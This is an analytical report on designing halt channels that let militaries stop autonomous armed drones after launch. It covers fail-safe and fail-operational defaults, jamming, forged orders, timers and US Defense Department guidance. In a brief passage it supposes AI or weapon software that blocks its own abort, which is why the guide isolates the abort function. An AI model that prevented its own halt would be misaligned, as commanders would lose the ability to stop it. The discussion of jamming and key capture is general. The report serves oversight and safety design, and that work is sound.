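# Fail-Safe and Fail-Operational Design for Military Halt Channels

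## What a halt channel is and the ways it can fail

A halt channel is the means by which a military stops its own weapons after releasing them. The term covers the path from an order to its effect: the person or system that sends the order, the radio or satellite link that carries it, the receiver on the weapon, and the mechanism that locks the trigger, cuts the engine or turns the aircraft round. Some weapons, such as rifle bullets, have no halt channel, but a drone that circles for hours before it attacks can have one. Test missiles often carry equipment that lets safety officers destroy them in flight.

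Militaries want halt channels because circumstances can change after a weapon is launched. A ceasefire may begin, a target may turn out to be a school bus, or the software may misbehave. But an enemy may also gain access to the channel and stop the weapon or, failing that, cut the owner off from it. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what the weapon will do if its channel breaks, goes quiet or is taken over by someone unauthorized. The terms for these choices (fail-safe, fail-secure, fail-operational) come largely from computer security, aviation and other civilian engineering, and do not always mean what a weapons buyer might assume.

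### Forty drones and one order

Suppose forty armed drones patrol a border. They fly themselves and may fire on military vehicles that cross it. A commander in a control station well behind the line can order them to stop, and will someday need to, perhaps because a truce has started or because refugees have filled the road. The rest of the time, the enemy would like the drones stopped so that its own vehicles can cross.

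A commander's decision to order a halt depends on what the commander can see. If the screens show forty healthy drones while one of them has begun to mistake tractors for armoured cars, nobody will order a halt. Vignard, in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, asks how operators would know that a weapon out of radio contact was still working correctly and had not been tampered with. Systems that learn also do surprising things when nothing is wrong with them, so operators who have grown used to surprises lose one way of spotting a fault.

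Next the commander has to send the order. If a stop button works at a single touch, someone will eventually press it by accident and stop the drones. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) gives the example of a kill switch that needs two separate actions in a fixed order. The second action takes extra time, so the guide also recommends controls that are quick to use and in the same place on every platform.

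The stop order must then reach the drones. Rushby's *Critical System Properties* (1993), a survey of how engineers build systems whose failure would be serious, describes several kinds of failure that fit a radio link well. A component may give no response (an omission failure), respond too late (a timing failure), or deliver a wrong value (a response failure). For the drones, this means a stop order that never arrives, arrives after the missile has left the rail, or arrives as gibberish. Hills and worn-out amplifiers can cause such failures, and so can an enemy. The US Department of Defense lists jamming, denial of service and takeover of control among the threats that a design should guard against. It adds that the abort function may need its own command pathway, so that a single cause cannot disable both ordinary control and the stop order.

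A drone's receiver has to check whether each command is genuine. According to the guide, an unmanned system should carry out only valid commands from whoever has authority over it. It should refuse anything else, report the refusal, and fall back on a preset action. The guide's examples of a preset action are "fail-safe, do nothing", but for an armed aircraft on patrol these can be opposites. If the drone responds to an invalid command by locking its weapons and going home, an enemy can trigger that response with even a crude forgery. If it instead carries on as before, a genuine stop order that arrives damaged won't stop it.

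The last part of the channel is the stopping mechanism. The Department of Defense recommends keeping the abort function separate from the artificial intelligence software, so that the software cannot prevent an abort. It also warns that one vehicle may not respond to a stop order sent to its whole group, and asks that each vehicle be capable of an individual abort. If each drone in a group of forty independently fails to oby one stop order in a hundred, the chance that all forty stop is 0.99 to the fortieth power, or about 67 percent, so at least one drone will continue about one time in three.

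This result depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. Vignard points out that a single software flaw may be present in every weapon of the same class. If all the failures came from one shared flaw, then at the same one-in-a-hundred rate the whole patrol would nearly always stop, but occasionally none of it would.

### Fail-safe, fail-secure and fail-soft

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes its glossary definitions of *fail safe* and *fail secure* from RFC 4949, an internet security glossary. A system that fails safe shuts down its functions in a way that prevents damage to specified data, property and life, although the failure "still might cause a security compromise". A system that fails secure instead shuts down in a way that preserves its secure state, although the failure "still might cause damage".

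The designer of an electric door lock has to choose what it does when the power fails. A fail-safe lock opens, so people can get out of a burning building, but a burglar can also walk in. A fail-secure lock stays shut, which keeps the burglar out but traps people inside if there is no other exit. A burglar who knows that the lock is fail-safe also has a good reason to cut the power.

Buildings often avoid this problem with a fail-secure lock and a handle that always works from the inside. That works because the people who need to get out are inside and the burglar is outside. Drones lack this separation, because their owner and their enemy are both outside and both reach the aircraft by radio.

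Fail-soft, in the NIST glossary, means ending only the affected, non-essential functions when something goes wrong. A fail-soft drone might lock its weapons and go on flying and filming. Somebody has to decide beforehand which functions are essential, and the answer for a quiet border may be wrong for a border under attack. (The grim relative of these terms is fail-deadly, for a system in which losing contact with the owner leads towards an attack instead of away from it.)

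### The two meanings of fail-operational

Fail-operational is the least clearly defined of the terms. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that recent work on automated driving widely uses the term without defining it, and that car safety standards largely do the same. Some definitions in the research literature were ambiguous, and the definitions were inconsistent with one another.

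Aviation has a firmer definition of "fail-operational", which comes from certifying airliners that land themselves in fog. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, guidance issued in May 2026, defines a fail-operational system as one that can complete the specified phases of an operation after any single component fails, once the aircraft has passed a designated point. For a landing, that point is typically the "alert height". Even under this definition, the right response to a fault depends on when it occurs. If a redundant part of the landing system fails above the alert height, the crew gives up the approach and goes around, but if it fails below that height, the landing continues.

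The definition also covers only the failure of a single component. Engineers usually protect against that with spare parts, sometimes several computers that vote on the answer, and Rushby notes that voting works only if the parts fail independently, or very nearly so. Failures from wear and tear are mostly independent, but failures caused by an enemy need not be. A jammer that covers the valley can silence the main radio and the spare on all forty drones at once.

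For a weapon, unlike a landing airliner, "fail-operational" can refer to two different functions. It can mean that the mission continues after a part fails, so the drone goes on patrolling and firing, or that the halt still works, so the commander can stop the drone. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully sell a "fail-operational" drone that nobody can stop. Much of the confusion in arguments about halt channels comes from switching between these two meanings, so the term always needs a qualifier, either "for the mission" or "for the halt."

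The table shows how each design handles the failure of a drone's main command radio. These are illustrations, and a real design could mix them.

| Design | What the drone does | What its owner accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Locks its weapons and flies home | A gap in the patrol |
| Fail-secure | Refuses all orders that it cannot check | A drone that may ignore its own commander |
| Fail-soft | Locks its weapons but keeps filming | Enemy vehicles crossing on camera |
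| Fail-operational for the mission | Patrols and fires as before | Attacks after the reason for them has gone |
| Fail-operational for the halt | Listens for a stop order on a second link | A second link for the enemy to attack |

Designers sometimes combine fail-operational and fail-safe requirements. Rushby quotes the engineers' formula "fail-op, fail-op, fail-safe" for a system that must keep working fully through two failures and need only reach a safe state at the third. He also observes that engineers who focus on keeping a service running are comfortable with systems that have no safe alternative to normal service, the classic case being aircraft flight control. Engineers who focus on preventing particular disasters are comfortable with problems such as the accidental release of weapons. An armed drone presents both kinds of problem, because its weapons can stop at once but its flight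 control cannot.

### What counts as a safe state

Each of these designs that ends in safety needs a safe state, a condition someone has chosen in advance as acceptably low in risk. For the drones, it might be weapons locked, engine idle on the ground, or return to base. Which of these is safe depends on where the drone is and what it is doing, since an idle engine is fine on a runway but dangerous over a town.

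A US Department of Defense guide likewise describes a safe state as one with an acceptable level of risk for the current mode of operation and the environment. Having weapons armed is therefore unsafe while a crew is moving a drone around a depot, but safe ("except to the enemy") when the drone is engaging a target. The guide's glossary, however, defines a safe state as one in which the system can do no harm to humans or other entities. An armed drone in the middle of an attack is in a safe state only under the first definition.

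The wording matters because the guide defines "fail safe" as going back to a predicted or known safe state. Under the first definition, a contractor could deliver a drone that stays armed when something breaks during an engagement and still call it fail-safe, which the guide's definition would rule out. Asking for a fail-safe halt channel therefore requires very little of a contractor unless the military also specifies the state the system must go to in each phase of the mission.

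### Two mistakes and three routes of attack

A halt channel can fail in two ways. In a missed halt, the owner orders the weapon to stop and it doesn't, as when drones keep shooting after a truce has started. In a false halt, the weapon stops when its owner wants it to continue, which can let enemy vehicles through. Both can happen to different drones in the same patrol. Some precautions against one failure make the other more likely. For example, a kill switch that requires two actions prevents accidental stops, but it also gives a frightened operator another step to get wrong when a stop is needed.

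Accidents cause both mistakes, but an enemy can cause them on purpose and choose when. It can do so in three ways: forging an order that the weapon accepts as its owner's, jamming the radio link so that the weapon receives nothing usable, or capturing the channel by getting hold of the secret keys that mark an order as genuine or of the people entitled to use them. Authentication, which checks that a message comes from its claimed sender, can defeat forging if the keys are safe, but it does nothing against jamming.

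Capture leaves the fewest traces on the drone, since an order sent with the right keys looks exactly like the commander's. It may also begin long before the war. Vignard warns that commercial hardware and software can bring deliberate backdoors or plain mistakes into a weapon, and that a long deployment gives an adversary more time to find them. Vignard asks whether an owner who discovered a flaw while contact was poor could repair the weapon remotely, recall it or at least shut it down. For the forty drones, a shutdown would have to go through the halt channel, which the enemy may have captured.

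Some attacks on a halt channel can cause either a false halt or a missed halt. A forged stop order causes a false halt. Captured keys can also cause one, and an enemy who controls the sending station can cause a missed halt as well by withholding a real order. The effect of jamming depends on how designers program the drones to respond to silence, since silence alone does not show what the owner wants. If the drones stop when they receive no signal, a jammer can cause a false halt at any time, but if they carry on, jamming causes a missed halt when the commander needs them to stop.

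## Why a jammed channel cannot tell a weapon what its owner wants

Suppose an enemy jams the radio link to the forty border drones on two different afternoons. In case A, refugees have filled the road and the commander is ordering the drones to stop. In case B, enemy vehicles are approaching and the commander wants the drones to carry on. In both cases the drones receive nothing usable, and each still has to do something.

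A drone's program can act only on its stored instructions, its clock, and whatever its receiver and cameras pick up. If these are all the same whether the owner wants the drone to stop or to carry on, the program will choose the same action in both cases, and that action will be wrong in one of them. A cleverer program would do no better, because the drone lacks the information to distinguish the two cases.

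Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define a component as knowing a fact only if the fact is true in every situation that looks the same to that component. A jammed drone therefore does not know that its owner wants it to stop, even when the owner does, because its situation looks the same when the owner wants it to continue. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a program that uses random numbers makes each decision with the same probability in any two situations it cannot tell apart. This is a standard result, restated by Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*.

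This argument holds only if the drone cannot distinguish the two cases, and sometimes it can. Its camera might show the refugees, for example. But then the drone is inferring what a sensible commander would want rather than receiving an order. That inference may be good when there are children on the road, but it will be worthless when diplomats have just signed a truce in a distant city, or when the halt was ordered because the drone's own software has begun to mistake tractors for armoured cars.

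### What the choice of default can change

A simple model, invented for this report, quantifies the dilemma. The owner continuously transmits one of two authenticated messages, "continue" or "halt", and the enemy cannot forge either. Jamming blocks the message with probability j. When the drone receives nothing, it stops with probability q, so it always carries on if q = 0 and always stops if q = 1.

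In case A, the halt order gets through with probability 1 − j, and the drone stops. With probability j the drone receives nothing, but it may still stop by default. The owner's stop therefore succeeds with probability

(1 − j) + jq = 1 − j(1 − q).

In case B, the enemy wants the drone to stop and the owner doesn't. The enemy gets its way only if the jamming works and the drone then stops by default, which happens with probability jq. Subtracting the enemy's chance from the owner's gives a measure of how much better the channel serves the owner:

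1 − j(1 − q) − jq = 1 − j.

The default, q, has dropped out. With jamming that works one time in five (j = 0.2), the figures are as follows.

| Response to silence | Owner's stop succeeds | Enemy's stop succeeds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry on (q = 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Stop half the time (q = 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Always stop (q = 1) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Changing the default from carrying on to stopping raises the owner's chance of halting the weapon by 20 percentage points, and the enemy's by the same amount. A missed halt has probability j(1 − q) in case A and a false halt has probability jq in case B, so the two always add up to j. Changing the default only alters how that total is divided, whereas making jamming harder reduces it. If j falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the gap between the owner's chance and the enemy's widens to 0.95, whatever the default is.

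The owner could produce the middle row without any randomness by programming twenty of the forty drones to stop when the channel goes silent and the other twenty to carry on. Successful jamming would then leave half the patrol on the border in both cases. This may be worse than either extreme, because twenty drones would be too few to hold off the vehicles but enough to hit the refugees.

The model also assumes that the drones normally receive a permission signal, a stream of "continue" messages. If the owner transmitted only when it wanted a halt, the drones would receive nothing for most of an ordinary day, and a drone that stopped on silence would stop whether or not anyone was jamming it. The gap would then be (1 − j)(1 − q), which is zero for a drone that always stops.

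A permission signal lets the owner order a halt by ceasing to transmit, but the order is clear only if the link is reliable. *Silence* (2018), a paper on how computers can inform one another by sending nothing, notes that the method depends on the sender not having crashed. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (Nataf, Goren and Moses, 2022) shows that a listener who receives nothing can infer only that either the sender has failed or the condition for staying quiet is true. For a drone under jamming, silence therefore means that either the enemy has cut the link or the commander wants a halt, and the drone cannot determine which.

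### When the enemy would rather let the order through

The model's most doubtful assumption is that j is the same in both cases. An enemy under attack from forty drones has no reason to block an order that would stop them, so jamming may be much less likely in case A than in case B.

Write j(A) and j(B) for the two probabilities. The gap becomes

1 − j(A)(1 − q) − j(B)q.

For a drone that always carries on, this is 1 − j(A), and for one that always stops, it is 1 − j(B). If jamming blocks 5 percent of halt orders but 40 percent of "continue" messages, carrying on gives a gap of 0.95 and stopping gives 0.60. Silence has become evidence in its own right, since it is eight times as likely when the owner wants the drones to continue. Swap the two percentages and stopping comes out ahead by the same margin. (The gap counts both mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are.)

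This is a serious argument for carrying on, but it holds only if the enemy knows a halt is coming. After a public truce, the enemy knows and can switch its jammers off. If the commander orders a halt after seeing refugees on a screen or noticing a software fault, the enemy probably doesn't know, and jammers already protecting its vehicles will keep running when the order is sent. For such halts, j(A) and j(B) may be nearly equal again.

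The probabilities also depend on the default. If drones stop when they receive nothing, the enemy can get vehicles across a border by jamming them, and will invest in doing so. If they carry on, jamming the command link won't stop the attack, though the enemy may still want to cut off the drones' video. A designer who measures j(B) with drones that carry on should expect it to rise if the drones are switched to stopping.

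An army's own jammers could also block its halt order by accident, because jammers affect whatever is in range, intended or not. In September 2026 NATO fighters shot down a Russian Gerbera drone over Lithuania. The country's president said that Ukrainian electronic warfare, the jamming or deceiving of an opponent's radio equipment, had apparently knocked it off course, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026). AP's *NATO jets down drone in Lithuanian airspace* (2026) cites officials who said the drone spent about half an hour in Lithuanian airspace and was probably carrying explosives. There is no sign that anyone was trying to halt it, so the incident is evidence only that interference can have dangerous unintended effects.

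Some people might block a halt deliberately. A drone crew that rejects a truce could fail to transmit the order. A weapon designed to stop when it receives no messages would still halt if the crew did nothing, but not if the crew held the keys and kept sending valid "continue" messages. A third party that wanted the war to go on, such as a militia left out of the peace talks, might jam the channel and would have a good chance of escaping blame. AP reports that even partial ceasefires between Russia and Ukraine have repeatedly collapsed within hours, with each side accusing the other of violations. Amid such accusations, a blocked halt order would look much like bad faith by the weapon's owner.

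The weapon's own software can also block a halt order. A fault that makes the commander want to stop a drone may also prevent the drone from acting on the order, so j(A) can be highest when a halt is most needed. Programming the drone to stop when it loses contact won't help if the same faulty software has to carry out the stop.

### The Two Generals' Problem

The Two Generals' Problem, from computer science, also concerns orders sent across enemy territory. Jim Gray, a database researcher, formalised it in 1978. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum describe it as the first problem proved unsolvable in distributed computing (computing by machines that must communicate).

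In Halpern and Moses's version, two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends the message "attack at dawn". A won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so General B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. But B won't attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on.

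The proof that this never ends is by induction on the number of messages delivered. Zero messages are not enough, because B has not heard of the plan. Now suppose k messages are not enough but k + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the other general must attack whether or not it arrives. The last message therefore makes no difference, so k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. The argument holds even if the messenger gets through every time.

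The generals lack common knowledge of the attack, which would require each to know of it, know that the other knows, know that the other knows this too, and so on without limit. Each delivered message adds at most one level of this knowledge.

A drone can stop without knowing whether the commander knows that the order arrived, and it loses nothing by stopping before the commander finds out. One delivered order is enough, so the Two Generals' Problem doesn't prove that no halt channel can work. The generals are stuck because a message might fail to arrive, while the drone is stuck only when messages actually fail. The proofs for both problems work by finding two situations that look the same to a general or drone that should act differently in them.

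The two generals' problem does apply when a halt has to be mutual. If two armies will each stop their drones only if certain that the other is stopping at the same moment, no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can give both that certainty.

The two sides can get close to certainty if they accept some risk. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum analyse a method, due to George Varghese and Nancy Lynch, in which the sides exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, R, after one of them secretly rolls an R-sided die. Both keep count of how far their knowledge of each other has progressed, and they disagree at the end only if the die matches one particular count. An enemy who must choose which messages to block without seeing the roll has at most a 1 in R chance of causing this. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no method can do better. With ten rounds, there is a 10 percent chance that one side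 acts alone, and reducing that to 1 percent takes a hundred rounds.

### Jammers that can run out of energy

A real jammer has to keep transmitting, which uses energy, but in the simple model jamming is a single event that either succeeds or fails. Several computer scientists have asked what happens if the jammer's energy is limited.

Gilbert, Guerraoui and Newport (2006), in *Of Malicious Motes and Suspicious Sensors*, imagine two people, Alice and Bob, trying to exchange a message while a third, Collin, can spoil up to β rounds. If Alice and Bob know β, they can repeat each message 2β + 1 times, so that genuine copies outnumber fakes. If they don't know β and have no authentication, Collin can delay them for somewhat more than 2β rounds, because Collin can send false messages as well as noise. With authentication, the exchange takes β + 1 rounds, because Collin can block only β of them.

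In this model a jammer can add noise to a radio channel but cannot make a transmission disappear, so a listener who hears quiet can be sure that nobody is sending. Gilbert and colleagues use the same property to show that Collin works by disturbing silence. The drone therefore seems able to recognise jamming, but it can't tell from the noise which message lies underneath. If the commander used quiet as the order to halt, the enemy could fill the quiet with noise, and the drone would again receive the same thing whether or not the commander had ordered a halt.

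Alice and Bob can also force a jammer to use much more energy than they do. King, Pettie and colleagues (2012), in *A Resource-Competitive Jamming Defense*, count one unit of energy for each time slot that anyone uses for sending, listening or jamming. In a stretch of 10,000 slots, Alice might send in about 200 random slots while Bob listens in about 200 random slots of his own. On average, they will overlap in about four. The jammer doesn't know which slots those will be, so even if it jams half of all the slots, the message will get through about 86 percent of the time. To do better, the jammer has to use more than 5,000 units, while Alice and Bob use about 200 each. If Bob still hasn't received the message, they try again over a longer stretch.

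A jammer that uses T units of energy forces Alice and Bob to use only about the square root of T each, ignoring constant factors. If the enemy can impersonate Bob and keep asking for the message again, that rises to about T to the power 0.62. Gilbert, King and colleagues proved in *(Near) Optimal Resource-Competitive Broadcast with Jamming* (2014) that no method can improve on the square root for a single receiver. With n receivers, each device uses even less energy, roughly the square root of T/n, so a large patrol is harder to exhaust than a lone drone.

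For a halt order, however, time usually matters more than energy. The method in the 2014 paper still takes a number of slots roughly proportional to T, so jamming delays the order even when it cannot block it. Zheng (2020) reports that spreading the message over C channels cuts the time to about T/C, again ignoring slower-growing factors.

These results help explain j, the chance that no order arrives in time. If a drone is thirty seconds from firing, the jammer needs only enough energy to run for thirty seconds. If the drone will be circling for six hours, a small battery-powered jammer may well run out first, and the commander can keep repeating the order until it does. But the mathematics guarantees delivery only after the jammer stops transmitting, and a state at war can afford enough diesel to keep a lorry-mounted jammer with its own generator running for much longer.

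### Ways out of the dilemma

The most direct solution is to lower j, with radios that are harder to jam or with more links. If each of three links failed independently one time in five, all three would fail 0.8 percent of the time, and the gap would rise from 0.8 to 0.992. Nataf and colleagues prove a related result about senders that crash, which is that if more senders go silent than can have failed, at least one is silent on purpose. If an enemy could never block more than two of a drone's three links, losing all three permission signals would show that the commander had stopped sending at least one. But under that assumption an ordinary halt order would get through on the third link anyway. The assumption is also hard to satisfy, since a single jammer covering the valley may block all three links.

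Telling jamming from a fault helps less than it might appear. Suppose that the 20 percent chance of silence consists of a 5 percent chance that the drone's radio has broken and a 15 percent chance that the enemy is jamming it, and that the drone can always tell which. If it stops for a broken radio and carries on through jamming, the owner's stop succeeds 85 percent of the time and the drone stops against its owner's wishes 5 percent of the time. The gap between these two rates is still 0.8. The owner does benefit, because false halts now come from broken radios at moments nobody chose, and an enemy can no longer cause one just by switching on a jammer. In practice, the enemy can try to make its jamming look like a fault.

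Some limits need no channel. A drone can carry a clock that sends it home after four hours, or a map with an edge that it will not cross. Jamming cannot extend the four hours, so the clock limits how long a missed halt can last. The clock runs regardless of refugees or truces, so it will also end patrols that the owner wanted to continue.

Designers can also change the default as the mission goes on. Airliners that land themselves in fog do something similar, abandoning the approach if a redundant part fails above a certain height and completing the landing if it fails below. A drone might stop when the channel goes silent during a quiet night, when a break in the patrol would do little harm, but carry on through silence during an assault. The gap would still be 1 − j at any moment, but the owner would be accepting each kind of mistake when it did the least harm. The timetable would have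 to stay secret, because an enemy that learned it could wait to jam the channel and move its vehicles until the hours when silence stops the drones.

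## The view that a weapon should stop when it loses contact

A jammed drone will sometimes do the wrong thing whatever its default, so choosing a default means choosing which mistake to risk. People who want weapons to stop when they lose contact would rather risk a false halt, which may leave a gap in the border, than a missed halt, which may kill the people on the road.

Supporters of this view point out that the commander released the forty drones because the country was at war, the road was empty and the software seemed to work. While the link works, the commander can withdraw permission if any of this changes. Once the link fails, the drones keep their permission even if those reasons no longer apply. The reasons will probably still apply after ten seconds, but after four hours there may be a truce or a crowd of refugees on the road. Supporters conclude that a machine should stop using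 force when nobody can correct it.

The law of war also supports this view. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. (The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it.) A commander who sees refugees on a screen but cannot reach the drones cannot suspend the attack unless the drones stop by themselves.

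An army can also replace a lost drone, whereas an unlawful attack may do damage that lasts for years. In a letter to the US defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that an accident with an autonomous weapon could lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights. Gallego added that this gives adversaries a reason to cause such accidents by manipulating weapons that the United States has fielded in a hurry. The letter concerned safeguards in general, not lost links, but it matters here because an enemy may sometimes gain more from a weapon that carries on, whereas arguments about false halts tend to assume that the enemy always wants it to stop.

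### The bombers that turned back

The best-known military use of this idea was a procedure that the US Strategic Air Command adopted for its nuclear bombers in the late 1950s, calling it "fail safe" and later "positive control". If radar seemed to show a Soviet attack, commanders could send the bombers towards their targets before anyone had decided to go to war. Each crew flew to a preset point outside Soviet territory and turned back there unless it received a coded order to continue, the go-code, and confirmed that it was genuine. Engineers had used the word "fail-safe" earlier, but the bomber procedure made it famous, with help from *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler in which the system goes wrong.

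If a broken radio, bad atmospheric conditions or Soviet jamming had kept the go-code from reaching the bombers, they would have gone home. The Soviet Union had a strong reason to jam the code, but the United States accepted that risk because bombers that attacked without an order would have started a nuclear war by accident.

The default also made the bombers more useful. Aircraft on a runway are easy to destroy, so commanders wanted them in the air early, even on a doubtful warning. They could launch on such a warning because the bombers would come back unless they received a further order. A border commander might likewise release forty drones on a vague report of movement, knowing that they will stop without continued permission.

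However, crews needed to receive the go-code only once. After a crew had received it and flown on, they would no longer turn back if they heard nothing, and a recall order would have had to reach them by radio. The procedure guarded against starting an attack by mistake but did little to stop one already under way. The drones on the border already have permission to fire, so losing contact will stop them only if that permission expires.

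### Permission that expires

Suppose the control station sends an authenticated "continue" message every second, and each valid message resets a timer on each drone. If the timer runs out, the drone locks its weapons and enters a preset safe state, such as circling in place or flying home. To stop the patrol, the commander sends a halt order and stops sending "continue" messages. Drones that receive the order stop at once, and the rest stop when their timers run out.

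Each message needs a time stamp or serial number that nobody can alter. Without one, somebody could record a genuine "continue" message and replay it after the commander stops transmitting. The timer should also run separately from the targeting software, because a fault that freezes the software could otherwise freeze the timer.

Designers also need a rule for resuming. Under the simplest rule, the next valid "continue" message unlocks the weapons, which makes sense because the message carries the owner's current permission. But a drone that has been out of contact for an hour may have been damaged or tampered with, so its owner may want a person to check it first. The rule affects how much an enemy can gain from a few seconds of jamming.

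### Ten seconds or ten minutes

The timer's length sets how long a drone can keep attacking after its owner loses the ability to stop it, and how long an enemy must jam the link to stop the drone. The table compares two timers for the border patrol. It assumes that each drone attacks about once an hour, that enemy vehicles need five minutes to cross the open ground, and that weapons unlock as soon as contact returns.

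| | 10-second timer | 10-minute timer |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time one drone can attack without contact | 10 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Total for forty drones | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Expected attacks in that time | 0.1 | 6.7 |
| Shortest jamming that stops the patrol | 10 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Jamming needed to cover the crossing | 5 minutes 10 seconds | 15 minutes |

Lengthening the timer from ten seconds to ten minutes makes the drones immune to brief jamming, but multiplies the time they can be out of control by sixty. It adds surprisingly little protection against an enemy who wants to cross the border. The enemy has to jam the valley until the timers expire, and then until its vehicles are across. The longer timer raises the total from about five minutes to fifteen, and an enemy that can jam for five minutes can probably jam for fifteen.

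The comparison changes if a person has to check each drone before its weapons unlock. If one operator takes a minute per drone, the last of the forty will be ready forty minutes after contact returns. Ten seconds of jamming would then leave most of the patrol locked throughout the crossing. If the drones fly home when the timer expires, a short burst of jamming could do their owner even more harm.

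Ordinary radio trouble matters less than jamming if messages are lost independently of one another. If one message in five is lost, the chance that any of the forty drones misses ten in a row during a four-hour patrol is about 5 percent. If half are lost, each drone will stop about seven times in a patrol. These stops are a nuisance if the weapons unlock a second or two later, but they would make the patrol useless if each one sent the drone home.

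These figures are a reason to use two timers. The drone could lock its weapons after ten seconds of silence and fly home only after ten minutes. A short interruption would then disarm the drone for little longer than the interruption lasted, and no drone would attack for more than ten seconds without contact. An enemy with enough power could still keep the weapons locked for as long as it liked.

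### The Pentagon's safety guide

The US Department of Defense's 2021 guide for unmanned systems recommends something close to this view. A system that unexpectedly loses communications for a preset time should revert to a safe state, and its control unit should immediately alert the operator to the loss. The guide doesn't suggest a length of time. A safe state under the guide can include armed weapons, so a drone could meet this recommendation without locking its weapons.

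A related precept, DSP-11, covers any failure that seriously affects safety, including a lost or corrupted link. The system should go to a state that its designers or operator chose beforehand, such as moving to a safe zone or, if necessary, crashing in one. The guide gives examples of systems that lacked a well-chosen state. An aircraft with no return point in its navigation software would keep flying after losing its command link until it was out of range. An unmanned boat with a snapped steering cable went to its preset safe state and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. The guide suggests that a remote shut-off switch would have been a better design.

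Under the precept DSP-2, an unmanned system should obey only valid commands from its "control entity" and have only one authorised controller at a time. But the guide defines a control entity to include authorised software as well as people, so a computer could send the "continue" messages while nobody was watching the drones. Stopping on silence ensures only that an operating drone is in contact with a transmitter. The owner has to make separate arrangements to ensure that a person is operating the transmitter.

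DSP-8 calls for an abort function that can immediately end a drone's movement, weapon firing or autonomous behaviour. The drone should then go to a safe state by itself and alert its controller. Designers should list the functions the abort covers and test it. The system should also be able to abort when it detects tampering or an internal fault, which would help when a halt order never arrives.

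The operational precept that matches DSP-8 is weaker because it gives the operator the ability to abort a mission only "if appropriate and feasible". Some such qualifier is reasonable, since radio waves may not reach a vehicle deep under water. But the wording also lets a manufacturer argue that a halt channel would be too expensive or too vulnerable. The guide's main check on this is that a programme that departs from a precept should record its engineering reasons, and the official responsible for accepting the risk should approve them.

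The guide also says systems should distinguish planned silence from unexpected silence. A drone might pass behind a ridge for twenty minutes, or its owner might stop transmitting to avoid revealing the control station. If the drone has the schedule, it need not treat the gap as a failure. But if the enemy jammed the link or the commander tried to order a halt during that gap, the drone would not detect it. An owner who plans a silence therefore accepts in advance the risk that the drone will miss a halt order.

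Old orders can cause trouble when contact returns. In another of the guide's examples, an aircraft loses its link just after receiving a command to fire, with its weapons already powered up. If the link comes back, the aircraft and weapons should default to "the planned or expected state", which could mean going home or completing the attack. The guide elsewhere recommends giving important commands a period of validity and limiting how long undelivered messages stay valid. With a short limit, the order to fire would expire while the link was down, and the commander would have to look at the road again before repeating it.

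Another precept, DSP-14, is a narrower stopping rule. During unexpected communications problems, a weapon should not select and attack targets that a human operator has not already chosen. Permission to attack the chosen targets should expire after a time that suits the mission. A drone following an approved column of tanks could finish its attack within that time, but it couldn't look for another column.

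### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The guide is only advice, but the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is binding policy within the department. It defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, and as autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further human input. The forty drones are autonomous under this definition because "military vehicles that cross the border" is a general class, not a specific group such as a particular formation of tanks.

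The 2012 version of U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting and attacking new targets when communications were degraded or lost. The weapons could still attack targets that an authorised operator had already selected, so even this rule did not require them to stop.

The 2023 version, which replaced the 2012 one, has no separate rule for lost communications, but its definitions lead to much the same result for semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon that began choosing its own targets when jammed would have an autonomous mode, and so would lose the exemption from senior review that semi-autonomous weapons get. Officials can waive that review for urgent military need.

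The directive gives autonomous weapons more freedom. It requires them to complete attacks within a time and area consistent with the intentions of their commanders and operators. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. If jamming has cut off the operator, the weapon must end the engagement. But losing contact alone doesn't trigger this rule. A border drone that lost contact in the first minute of a four-hour patrol could go on attacking vehicles inside its permitted area for the rest of the patrol, if its commanders and operators intended it to operate that long.

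Some autonomous weapons are also "operator-supervised", meaning they are designed so that operators can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon system fails. The directive's definition of failure lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes, as the 2012 version did (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Together, the two definitions suggest that an operator should still be able to end an attack when the link is jammed. Having the weapon stop when it loses contact would be one way to arrange this, though the directive does not require it. The definition of failure also makes clear that reducing risk does not mean "never engaging targets".

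These rules may be out of date. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. In July, the online law and policy journal Just Security described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline.

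### Human circuit breakers

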